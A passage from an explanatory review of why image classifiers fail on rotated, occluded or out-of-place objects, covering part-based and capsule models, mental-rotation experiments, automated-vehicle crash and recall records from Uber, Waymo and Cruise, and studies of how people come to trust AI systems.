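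The pattern was the same for two convolutional networks, a vision transformer and CORnet-S, a network with feedback loops modelled on the brain. If the processing explanation were right, CORnet-S should have done better on rotations in depth. Its failure suggests that feedback alone isn't enough, at least for a network trained only to label pictures. All the networks were fairly small, and some orientations counted as successes even though the network's accuracy on them was barely above chance.

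### More pictures or more varied pictures?

Madan et al. and Cooper et al. both kept the number of pictures fixed and found that variety mattered. Cooper et al. also got consistent results with half as many pictures, and pretraining on ImageNet made no meaningful difference.

The networks with the largest training collections handled Abbas and Deny's videos of everyday objects almost as well as standard photographs, which is the best evidence for the value of scale. A larger collection also contains more angles, so this result doesn't separate the effect of amount from the effect of variety. But it does suggest that collecting more photographs can be enough for mildly unusual views. It wasn't enough for strongly rotated objects, on which SWAG did no better than the Noisy Student network despite learning from 12 times as many photographs.

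### Making arrangement the useful clue

Researchers can test the shortcut explanation by controlling which clues are useful. In *Configural processing as an optimized strategy for robust object recognition* (2024, final version 2025), Jang, Sinha and Boix trained networks to identify composite figures made of letters. Some networks could use only the arrangement, and others only the local features. They then changed the figures, for example by rotating them, resizing them or using a new set of features.

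The networks that had learned to use arrangement were robust to these changes. This supports both parts of the shortcut explanation, because the networks used arrangement when the task required it and became more robust as a result. The result also makes sense geometrically, because turning a whole figure changes how each letter looks but keeps the relative distances between the letters the same.

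When both clues were available, the networks relied mainly on arrangement. This is surprising because researchers usually describe ImageNet classifiers as relying on local features whenever possible. The preference for local features therefore can't be a fixed property of neural networks. It may come from ImageNet, where thousands of local features help predict the label and arrangement seldom distinguishes two categories.

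Other studies also suggest that training affects whether a network uses the arrangement of features. Strehle and colleagues found that networks trained to identify faces are sensitive to the distances between features. Doshi (2025) reports in *PLOS Computational Biology* that standard convolutional networks don't join separate edge fragments into a longer contour, as people do, but can learn to with further training. These networks have no feedback, so a single pass is enough for this task. In tests with visual anagrams, models of similar design also differed greatly, and Doshi and colleagues concluded that models should learn to combine texture with arrangement rather than rely on only one of them.

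However, letters on a flat surface don't hide one another when they rotate. A network that uses the arrangement of parts still has to find those parts, and as the calculation for the bicycle seen from above showed, it may not find any wheels. Jang and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that arrangement helps with rotation within the picture, but not that it would help with a bus seen from below.

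### Capsules and constellations

Instead of relying on training to make a network use arrangement, one can build parts and their relations into its design. Capsule networks are the best-known attempt. An ordinary unit outputs a single number, which is high if its feature is present. A capsule outputs a list of numbers that can also describe the part's pose, such as its position, angle and size. Each capsule for a part then predicts the pose of the whole object. If $u_i$ is the output of the capsule for part $i$, its prediction for object $j$ is

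$$\hat u_{j|i} = W_{ij}\,u_i$$

where the matrix $W_{ij}$, which the network learns, represents where that part belongs on that object. A front wheel might predict a bus whose centre is above and behind it. If the rear wheel and the windows predict the same bus, the network strengthens their connections to the capsule for "bus". If the parts lie about at random, their predictions disagree and the connections stay weak. Researchers call this step routing, and Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues describe it as an explicit way of binding parts to wholes.

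In theory, this solves the problem of the overturned bus. When a bus rolls onto its side, the poses of all its parts change together, so the parts' predictions of the whole bus's pose still match, now for a bus on its side. The same matrices $W_{ij}$ work in every pose, so the network doesn't need to be trained on each pose.

Capsule networks have been disappointing in practice. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness*, note that they are hard to extend to collections as large as ImageNet. They also cite several studies in which capsules had no advantage over ordinary networks against adversarial examples, which are pictures with tiny pixel changes designed to cause mistakes. Adversarial examples leave the pose unchanged, so these results don't refute the idea that explicit relations help with pose. But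 routing can only combine parts that the network has already found, so the earlier layers still have to recognise a wheel from below and estimate its angle.

Older compositional models also had explicit parts. In the late 1990s and 2000s, some researchers treated an object as a constellation of parts and added up two kinds of evidence:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i (\text{response to part } i) + \log\frac{P(\text{arrangement}\mid\text{object})}{P(\text{arrangement}\mid\text{background})}$$

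A bag-of-features model has only the sum on the left. The term on the right lowers the score of a dismantled bicycle because its parts are in unusual places for a bicycle. According to Li and colleagues, researchers largely abandoned such models because they were less accurate than deep networks.

Li and colleagues revived the approach in a model called ROCK, which uses a deep network to find the parts. The network marks every pixel that belongs to, say, a bird's head, torso or leg. A fixed procedure then checks which parts touch and compares the result with a list of rules, such as that a bird's torso connects to its head and legs. The score for category $c$ is

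$$S_c = \frac{\sum_r N_r\, m_r\, P_r}{\sum_r N_r}$$

where $m_r$ is 1 if the two parts in rule $r$ touch and 0 if they don't, $P_r$ is the network's confidence in those parts added up over their area, and $N_r$ is how often the two parts touched in the training pictures. If heads touched torsos in 900 pictures and wings touched torsos in 300, the head counts three times as much as the wing.

When the researchers altered pixels to fool a ResNet-50, ROCK still classified 33.9% of the pictures from 125 categories correctly, compared with 9.3% for ResNeXt-101, a larger convolutional network. In *PartImageNet++ Dataset*, a later paper with the same lead author, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that tests may overstate ROCK's robustness. Attackers usually find harmful pixel changes by following the slope of the loss, and ROCK's rule-checking step has no slope to follow.

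ROCK's rules are well suited to unusual poses because a rule like "the head touches the torso" still holds when a bird is upside down, unlike "the head is above the torso". The weak point is again the network that finds the parts, a convolutional network trained on ordinary photographs. It may well miss the head of an upside-down bird, which leaves ROCK with nothing to check. The rules are also quite loose, since a bird with its head attached to the wrong end of its torso would satisfy them.

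### Training with labelled parts

If a network learns the wrong parts by itself, researchers can train it on images with the correct parts labelled. Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2023), in *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, trained a two-stage model on photographs in which annotators had outlined parts. The first stage marks the parts, and the second, a tiny classifier, does not receive the photograph. In one version, it receives only five numbers for each part: how strongly the first stage detected it, the two coordinates of its centre, its height and its width.

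The researchers compared this model with a ResNet-50 of similar size. They trained both on pictures in which each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, could change by up to 8. They chose versions of the part model that did at least as well as the ResNet on unaltered pictures.

| Task | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, altered | Part model, ordinary | Part model, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
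| 11 broad categories from ImageNet | 90.6% | 7.7% | 90.8% | 24.1% |
| People or vehicles in street scenes | 96.7% | 52.5% | 97.1% | 63.0% |
| Five common categories | 80.2% | 12.6% | 88.5% | 29.5% |

The part models also relied less on texture and were less affected by noise and by changes in the background. In these tests, making a classifier decide entirely from parts made it more robust, which counts against the simple claim that networks fail because they use parts. They may fail because of which parts they learn and how they combine them. An ordinary classifier learns any pattern that lowers the loss, including fingers around a fish, and may mostly add up the evidence. Sitawarin and colleagues' model had to find parts that people had chosen, and it received their positions and sizes.

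The comparison is confounded, though, because the outlines used to train the part model also marked which pixels belonged to the object, while the ResNet-50 was trained only on category labels. Some of the improvement, especially with changed backgrounds, may come from this extra information.

*PartImageNet++ Dataset* extends the approach to all 1,000 ImageNet categories. Fifty annotators spent about 8,000 hours outlining 406,364 parts in 100,000 photographs. The list of parts for each category came from the online database Wikidata where possible (a hammer has a handle, a striker and a hammerhead) and otherwise from volunteers. A few objects, such as flatworms, have no obvious parts, so the whole object counted as one part.

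The researchers trained a program on these outlines and used it to mark parts in the remaining ImageNet photographs. They then trained a ResNet-50 to predict both the parts and the category. The extra layers for predicting parts were present only during training, so the finished classifier was an ordinary ResNet-50. The next table compares this classifier with the same network trained without parts, and with a two-stage model that classifies images from the parts alone. In this comparison, each colour value could change by up to 4.

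| Training | Ordinary pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Category labels only | 67.1% | 38.1% |
| Only the hand-drawn parts | 65.5% | 33.0% |
| Hand-drawn and automatic parts | 67.8% | 39.1% |
| Two-stage model | 67.3% | 38.7% |

The gains are much smaller than Sitawarin and colleagues', perhaps because the basic network was already strong or because having 1,000 categories makes a list of parts less useful. With only the hand-drawn outlines, the network did worse than with none, probably because it fitted too closely to the photographs that had them. The two-stage model did no better than the ResNet-50 that was simply trained to find parts, despite being more than twice as large. So the benefit seems to come from learning to predict parts, and making the network base its decision on them adds nothing. Learning about parts also made the network's mistakes slightly more like people's,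 but training on altered pictures had a much larger effect.

These improvements may not carry over to unusual poses, since overturning a bus changes an image by far more than a few pixel values. But they are evidence for the shortcut explanation, because a richer training signal led an unchanged design to learn better features.

Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues tested the opposite approach, building levels for objects and parts into a model without showing it any labelled parts. Their models found only about 2% of the parts that annotators had marked. For about a third of those, the object to which the model assigned the part also matched a marked object, and more than 96% of these few assignments were correct. Their best version answered 48.6% of questions about pictures correctly, compared with 49.3% for a similar system that used the same visual features without any grouping. As with ROCK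 and capsules, finding the parts was apparently the first obstacle.

### A network that rotates objects

Khazoum, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments*, tested the 3D and processing explanations together. They used a classic psychological task in which a person sees two figures, each made of ten cubes with three bends, and decides whether they are the same figure seen from different sides or mirror images. Adding up local features can't solve the task, because both figures have the same cubes and the same kinds of bend.

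Khazoum and colleagues first watched people compare figures in virtual reality. People were right 91.1% of the time when they could only look, and 95.3% when they could turn one figure with a thumbstick. They used the thumbstick about once per trial and often stopped while the figures were still up to 45° apart. The researchers took this as a sign that people compare rough descriptions of the figures instead of aligning them exactly.

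Their model works in three steps:

- An encoder turns each picture into a three-dimensional grid of numbers. During training, it received pairs of pictures of the same figure from different sides. A program rotated the grid for one picture by the angle between them, and the model had to reproduce the other picture from the result. The grid therefore had to represent the figure's solid shape, including sides hidden from view.
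- A transformer turns the grid into a description of how to get from each cube to the next, such as "up, up, left, back".
- A small network compares the two descriptions. It answers "same" or "mirror image", or else orders a turn of 90° or 180°. The model then rotates one of the grids and repeats the last two steps.

Khazoum and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the model to find out which ones mattered. They tested every version on figures that were not in its training data.

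| Version | Accuracy on new figures |
|---|---|
| Complete model | 96.1% |
| No rotation steps | 97.0% |
| No 3D grid | could not describe the figures |
| Ordinary convolutional network or vision transformer | about 50% (chance) |

The ordinary networks were almost perfect on the figures they had trained on but performed at chance on new ones, unless the figures were rotated within the picture plane. Cooper and colleagues found the same difference between rotation in the picture plane and rotation in depth, using different objects and a different task. Together, the two results make the 3D explanation considerably more convincing than either would alone.

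The model with the 3D grid differed from the ordinary networks in its training as well as its design. Its encoder learned from 50,000 pairs of pictures and the rotations between them, while the ordinary networks learned from the answers "same" and "mirror image". An ordinary network might learn something similar from the same pairs. The test also didn't include overturned objects, because the figures always stayed upright and turned only around a vertical axis.

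The model did just as well without the rotation steps, which is the most important result for the processing explanation. Once it had a good description of each figure, it could compare the two in a single pass. The rotation steps helped only when Khazoum and colleagues reduced the comparison network from three layers to one. The one-layer network scored 96.1% with the steps and 86.2% without them, so repeated processing can make up for having too few layers. A large modern network already has enough layers, so if it fails on unusual poses, more steps with the same features may not help much.

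That conclusion depends on whether recognising a bus is like comparing two unfamiliar figures made of cubes. Khazoum and colleagues point out that psychologists disagree about whether people use mental rotation to recognise everyday objects. People take longer to recognise a rotated lawn mower, but they may spend the extra time on something else, such as finding a part that identifies it.

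## Crash and recall records of automated vehicles

The experiments described so far test a network on one picture at a time. In an automated car, networks are part of a larger system that also measures distances, tracks objects and controls braking. If the car hits something in an unusual position, the fault may lie in the component that identifies objects or elsewhere in the system. Crash investigators and manufacturers sometimes record which component failed, and a few of their reports concern objects that were oddly turned, hidden or out of place.

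### Five steps from sensor to brake

The work of an automated car divides roughly into five steps:

- **Sensing.** Cameras, radar and lidar collect data. Lidar is a scanner that measures distances by timing the reflections of laser pulses.
- **Classification.** Software picks out objects in the data and labels each one, for example as a vehicle or a pedestrian.
- **Tracking.** Software links detections of the same object over time, which gives the object's speed and direction.
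- **Prediction.** Software estimates where each object will go next.
- **Planning.** Software decides how the car should steer and brake.

A classification error isn't necessarily dangerous, but it matters when later steps depend on the label. Lidar can detect an overturned bus as a large solid object in the road whatever its label, so a car that brakes for any solid object in its way can stop for the bus without classifying it correctly.

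### A woman pushing a bicycle in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber had fitted the car with an experimental driving system, and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if needed. The US National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

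The sensors detected the woman in good time, radar 5.6 seconds before impact and lidar 0.4 seconds later. The system could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", and it repeatedly changed its classification of her.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Source of the label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | radar | none |
| 5.2 | other | lidar | stationary |
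| 4.2 | vehicle | lidar | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | lidar | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | lidar | alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | lidar | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | lidar | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | lidar | stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | bicycle | lidar | in the car's way |

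Uber's system used an object's label to predict its path. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and it treated an "other" object as stationary. It normally also used the object's earlier positions, but it discarded these whenever the label changed. Each new label for the woman therefore erased the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road.

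A rough calculation shows how much this cost. Uber limited the system's braking to a deceleration of $a = 7$ m/s², which could build up by at most $j = 5$ m/s³. Reaching full braking therefore took $t_1 = a/j = 1.4$ seconds. From a speed $v$, the stopping distance is

$$d = \Big(v t_1 - \frac{j t_1^3}{6}\Big) + \frac{\big(v - \tfrac{1}{2} j t_1^2\big)^2}{2a}$$

The bracketed term is the distance the car covers while the braking builds up, and the last term is the distance at full braking. At 45 mph, or about 20 m/s, the total is 26 + 16 = 42 metres. The car was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, and about 46 metres from it 2.5 seconds before, when the system labelled the woman a bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the next lane. If the system had predicted that she would keep crossing, the car could still just have stopped.

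The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to stop within those limits. Its planning step then delayed braking for another second, because Uber was concerned about false alarms. During that second, the system checked the hazard or waited for the operator to take over, but gave her no warning. It then planned only a gradual slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

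The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She had been looking at her phone and would probably have had time to react if she had been watching the road. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors. In its findings, it described the trouble with classification and prediction as a limitation that Uber should have planned for, but did not name it as the probable cause.

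### Did the Tempe car fail to find her parts?

The label alternated first between "vehicle" and "other", then between "bicycle" and "other". It was never "pedestrian". A system that adds up evidence from parts might waver between "bicycle" and "pedestrian", since wheels and a frame are evidence for the first and legs and a torso are evidence for the second. The recorded labels don't show that pattern.

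The investigators' timeline also attributes every label to radar or lidar rather than the cameras. In the recordings from two forward-facing cameras, the woman first becomes visible about two seconds before impact, beginning with her shoes and the rims of the bicycle's wheels. Most of the labels came before then. The system combined all three kinds of sensor, so the cameras may have influenced the last few labels, but the record doesn't show that an image classifier made the mistake. The research on ImageNet networks therefore applies to this crash only by analogy. A program that labels clusters of lidar points might also rely on local features, but nobody has published a test of whether Uber's did.

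The NTSB instead states that the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design didn't allow for jaywalkers. If so, the system relied on context in a way its engineers had built in, unlike the networks that learned to associate cows with grass. But the investigators don't explain how the lack of a crosswalk affected the label. They also write that the system could predict that someone away from a crosswalk would cross if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, so the design did allow for jaywalkers to some extent.

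The sensor data were good enough to classify the woman correctly. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, Uber replayed the data through its September 2018 software. The newer version classified her as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before impact, and would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. It also kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed. But Uber had made other changes too, so it's unclear from the replay what corrected the label.

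Volvo simulated the car's own emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her path and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but they suggest that a simpler system running alongside Uber's system could have compensated for the wrong labels Uber's system produced.

### Two collisions with one pickup truck

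The record most similar to the overturned bus involves a pickup truck that was being towed backwards in Phoenix on December 11, 2023. The tow truck was driving straight along a turn lane, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the next lane. A driverless car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, approached from behind in that lane and hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

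Nobody was hurt, and Waymo updated the software in all its cars over the following weeks. It then filed a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. A recall of a driverless fleet may involve only a software update.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the problem to prediction, stating that the company's system "may have incorrectly predicted the future motion of the towed vehicle". The wheels at the trailing end of the pickup were turned to one side, so the pickup stayed at an angle to the tow truck and didn't follow in its tracks. The filing doesn't mention any failure to detect the pickup or classify it as a vehicle. Waymo's public account, *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), gives the same explanation and attributes the wrong prediction to a "persistent orientation mismatch"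 between the two vehicles.

The unusual pose therefore mattered, but apparently not because it made the pickup hard to identify. On an ordinary road, a vehicle at an angle to its lane is usually turning or changing lanes. A system that had learned to predict a vehicle's path from its orientation might have expected the pickup to move out of the way. This is a guess, since Waymo hasn't published what its system predicted. If the guess is right, the error resembles those caused by the shortcuts that image classifiers learn, because a cue that nearly always works in ordinary traffic failed in an unusual scene. But the cue would be the orientation of the whole vehicle, which a system could use whether or not it recognised the pickup from its parts.

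The second collision adds little evidence about how often such errors happen. Both cars ran the same software and met the same pickup in the same position, so the second car was likely to repeat the first one's mistake. Two human drivers would have been more likely to react differently from each other.

### A pedestrian under a Cruise car

On October 2, 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car in the next lane. The car belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. It hit her, then moved forward again and dragged her about 20 feet. The main published account is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's Public Utilities Commission.

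The published explanation attributes the error to the car misidentifying the type of collision, not to a classifier failing to recognize a person in a very unusual pose and mostly out of sight. By the time the woman was beneath the car, most of her body had left the lidar's view, and the car treated the impact as one from the side. It pulled over, which is sensible after a minor bump because it clears the lane, but it should have stayed where it was with a person underneath.

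According to the record, the fault therefore lay in the car's assessment of the collision, which falls between tracking and planning. Better recognition of hidden objects might not have been enough, since even an ideal classifier can't identify what the sensors don't detect. But a system could have inferred that someone who was in front of the car a moment ago, and had not been seen leaving, was probably still there. The occlusion experiments with photographs don't test this ability, because each photograph is classified separately and part of the object is always visible.

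In its report, Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise had told regulators and explicitly left the safety of the cars to people with engineering expertise. A separate consultancy, Exponent, analysed the technical causes. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company's meetings with officials the next day. In those meetings, Cruise played or tried to play the full video but didn't point out the dragging, and a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. If another agency had not told California's Department of Motor Vehicles about the dragging, the department might have known only that the car had hit someone.

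### Closed lanes and hand signals

Waymo's more recent recalls mostly involve scenes in which the usual rules of the road don't apply. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 driving systems, describes 13 cases of cars entering freeway construction zones. On six occasions in April 2026, cars in Phoenix drove past signs marking a ramp as closed. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

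Waymo says that in the May cases the system wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first would be a planning error and the second an error in recognising the scene. The software update addressed both, so one can't infer the cause from the update.

A car could also detect every cone correctly and still fail to recognise a construction zone, if it did not register that a row of cones closes the lane behind it. This somewhat resembles the arrangement claim applied to a whole road, because the same cones stacked on a lorry would not close a lane. The comparison is only an analogy, because the filing does not show whether the cars had detected the cones.

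Waymo began installing the update on June 16 and returned to the freeways on June 25, but the problem came back. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo stopped its freeway rides across the country. It filed another recall in November, this time for all 4,488 of its vehicles, and at the end of the month it still had no permanent fix. There were 13 incidents before the update and 11 after it, but we can't tell whether the update helped without knowing the number of freeway miles driven in each period.

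In one of the incidents, a Waymo car tried to get past a rolling roadblock, in which police cars zigzag slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls being confused the first time he saw this manoeuvre, but staying behind the swerving patrol car because its lights were on and the officer clearly didn't want to be passed. The police car is a familiar object in a normal pose, so the difficulty is working out what the officer wants other drivers to do.

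The second November recall concerned officers who direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The failure appears to involve occlusion, but an order to stop still applies when the officer is out of sight, so the car needed to keep acting on something it could no longer detect, as in the Cruise crash.

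Two earlier recalls separate recognition from response more clearly.

| Recall | What the cars did | What they had evidently recognised |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | Stopped or began to stop for a bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, then drove on too early | the bus and its signal |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | Slowed down for a flooded lane on faster roads but didn't stop | water that might be too deep to cross |

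The descriptions come from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Inception-v3 labelled an overturned bus a snowplough, whereas Waymo's cars recognised upright school buses well enough to stop for them but still broke the law by passing them. Claims Journal reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the remedy had worked, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo installed it.

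Another recall, of 1,212 Waymo vehicles, followed 16 minor collisions with gates, chains and other obstacles between 2022 and 2024, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Waymo recalls over 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes*. These collisions are better candidates for recognition failures. A chain across a driveway is thin, and a network might never have learned to treat it as a barrier. But a car could also detect the chain and misjudge its height or distance, which would result in the same kind of collision.

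### Waymo's count of injury crashes

These incidents come from a fleet with a good overall record. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports Waymo's own estimate that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the difference as 841 crashes. If 841 is 82% of the expected number, human drivers would have had about 1,026 injury crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had about 185.

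Unlike the second number, which is a count, the first is an estimate of something that didn't happen, so it depends on how well Waymo matched its cars with human drivers on similar roads. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, calls the results promising but advises caution about the method. Loupia also notes that Waymo's advantage was larger for crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, the kind of road user that Uber's system failed to identify in Tempe.

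An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, found a somewhat smaller advantage. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco.

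Waymo's strong safety record is consistent with its recalls, partly because the collisions with the towed pickup and the incidents in closed lanes injured no one and so wouldn't count as injury crashes. A fleet average also barely reflects how the cars perform in scenes they rarely encounter.

### What one can learn from a crash

Unlike experiments with pictures, case reports provide evidence that unusual scenes cause trouble on real roads, even for systems with several kinds of sensor and years of engineering behind them. The reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody files one when a car passes an oddly towed truck safely. Waymo described the pickup's position as exceptionally rare, but the cars might fail in nearly every such encounter or in one out of a hundred.

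The reports also rarely give more detail than which of the five steps failed. The phrase "incorrectly predicted the future motion" identifies the step but not what the software had learned about towed vehicles. NHTSA's form has a field for the cause of a defect, but Waymo entered "NR", for "not reported", in its filing on the pickup and left the field empty in its filing on construction zones. Manufacturers fill in these forms themselves and have little reason to publish details that could help competitors or lawyers.

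Even a complete log of labels, like the one from Tempe, is compatible with several explanations. The system may have added up evidence from parts that together matched no category well. It may have had too few lidar points at that distance to label the object more accurately, or it may have given too much weight to the missing crosswalk. Any of these could make the label keep changing.

An engineer with the recorded sensor data could test these explanations as researchers test image classifiers, by changing one thing at a time. Removing the bicycle from the lidar data would show whether the mixture of parts confused the system, and moving the woman and her bicycle to a crosswalk would show whether the location did. Uber instead replayed the same scene with updated software, because the investigators had asked what difference the company's changes since the crash would have made.

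## What these failures mean for trust in safety-critical systems

Most people who rely on an image-recognition system never see its test results or crash reports. They judge it by what they have watched it do, and a few successes can lead them to expect too much:

1. A person sees a classifier label many photographs of school buses correctly.
2. The person supposes that it recognises buses as people do.
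3. People recognise a bus on its side, so the person expects the classifier to recognise one too.
4. The person relies on the classifier in situations that nobody has tested.

The assumption that the classifier recognises buses as people do is weak, because BagNet shows that a classifier can do well on ordinary photographs without doing so.

A classifier can depend on an object's parts and still fail to find them from a new angle. This is easier to overlook when people are told that the classifier recognizes a bus by its wheels and windows. Many people would describe their own recognition of a bus in a similar way, and an overturned bus still has wheels and windows, so they may expect the classifier to recognize it.

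This argument removes one reason for trust, but it is not evidence that any particular system is dangerous. Elder, who studied the flipped silhouettes, gave a more direct reason for distrust. Elder told YFile that because road users block one another from view, a traffic-monitoring system that perceives only separate fragments could misjudge the risks to vulnerable people. This concern would apply to a system that works like BagNet, but much less to models that can use the arrangement of parts.

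### Do people really reason this way?

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, studied how people predict ChatGPT 3.5's performance on school mathematics problems. ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems and people solved 67%. The problems that people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT than the others, but participants expected it to do worse on them. Participants also lowered their expectations more after seeing it fail on a problem that is easy for people than after seeing it fail on a hard one.

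In a second experiment, people were better at one set of problems (78% against 66% for the AI) and the AI was better at another (66% against 23%), so the best policy was to use people for the first set and the AI for the second. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for everything, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box".

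In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 judgements of how one answer from a language model changes people's expectations about another. They used these to estimate which questions people would give to each model. Where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose for them, because their successes made people overconfident. According to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people also expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

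None of these experiments involved overturned buses, and the language models in them are old. The experiments are still fairly good evidence about people, who have probably changed less since then than the models have.

### Explanations that show parts

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested in *HIVE* whether pictures of a model's evidence help people notice its mistakes. Participants saw a photograph of a bird and an explanation of the model's decision, without species names, and judged whether the decision was correct. For two of the models, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, the explanations showed areas of the photograph matched to small patches from training pictures, such as a similar head or wing.

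| Type of explanation | Correct decisions accepted | Wrong decisions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM (heatmap for an ordinary network) | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet (heatmap) | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet (matching patches) | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree (matching patches in a decision tree) | 66.0% | 62.8% |

Participants accepted more than half of the wrong decisions, whichever explanation they saw. Even BagNet's heatmaps, which show exactly what evidence it used, didn't help much. When BagNet had misclassified a photograph and participants had to pick the correct species from four heatmaps, they were right 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

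Kim and colleagues had no group that judged the decisions without explanations, so the table can't show that explanations increased trust. The participants weren't bird experts, and *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the study for hiding some of the information that such models use. But other experiments also found signs of misplaced trust. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), people estimated ages from photographs with a model's help, and faulty explanations didn't significantly reduce their trust in it. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), participants tended to have more confidence in a wrong answer when the model gave more explanation.

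Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, asked people to predict whether a classifier would label a picture correctly. People predicted better when they could also see the pictures that the classifier's early layers represented as most similar to it. Perhaps this gave them some idea of what the classifier treats as alike, which they would otherwise have had to guess from their own sense of similarity.

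### Ten pictures in 10,000

A high test score is better evidence than a few successes, but it can hide almost total failure on unusual poses. Suppose that ten of a test's 10,000 images (0.1%) show an object in an unusual pose. Failing on six of those ten lowers a model's overall accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points. If the model is right about 90% of the time, its accuracy varies by about five times that much by chance from one set of 10,000 images to another.

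Getting all ten right would not prove much either. If the images are independent samples and the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of ten successes in a row is $(1-p)^{10}$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{10} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$$

So a model with a perfect score on these images could still fail on about a quarter of unusual poses. To bring this upper bound on the failure rate below 1%, it would have to make no errors on 299 such images. Testers collecting images at random would need roughly 300,000 to find that many. The 299 images would also have to be independent, and ten frames from a video of one overturned bus are closer to a single sample.

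Testing a model on unusual poses and unusual contexts separately isn't enough, because the two together can lower accuracy more than the separate results suggest. In *OOD-CV-v2* (2023), an unusual pose lowered a classifier's accuracy by 11.4 points, from 85.2% to 73.8%, and an unusual context lowered it by 6.6 points. Together they lowered it by 24.5 points. If each had removed the same fraction of correct answers as it did alone, as in Abbas and Deny's formula for rotated and resized objects, the combined drop would have been about 17 points.

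### Consistency on easy questions

Current models are much better than the classifiers in most of these experiments, but they still make mistakes on visual questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions in November 2026. The questions come in 136 families of four, and those within a family differ only in details such as names or layout. More than half of the questions include an image, and a typical one asks how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

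Each model answered every question six times. The consistency score estimates how often a model would be right on four tries at all four questions in a family, or 16 correct answers in total. If a model gives $c_j$ correct answers out of six to question $j$, its score for the family is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \binom{c_j}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

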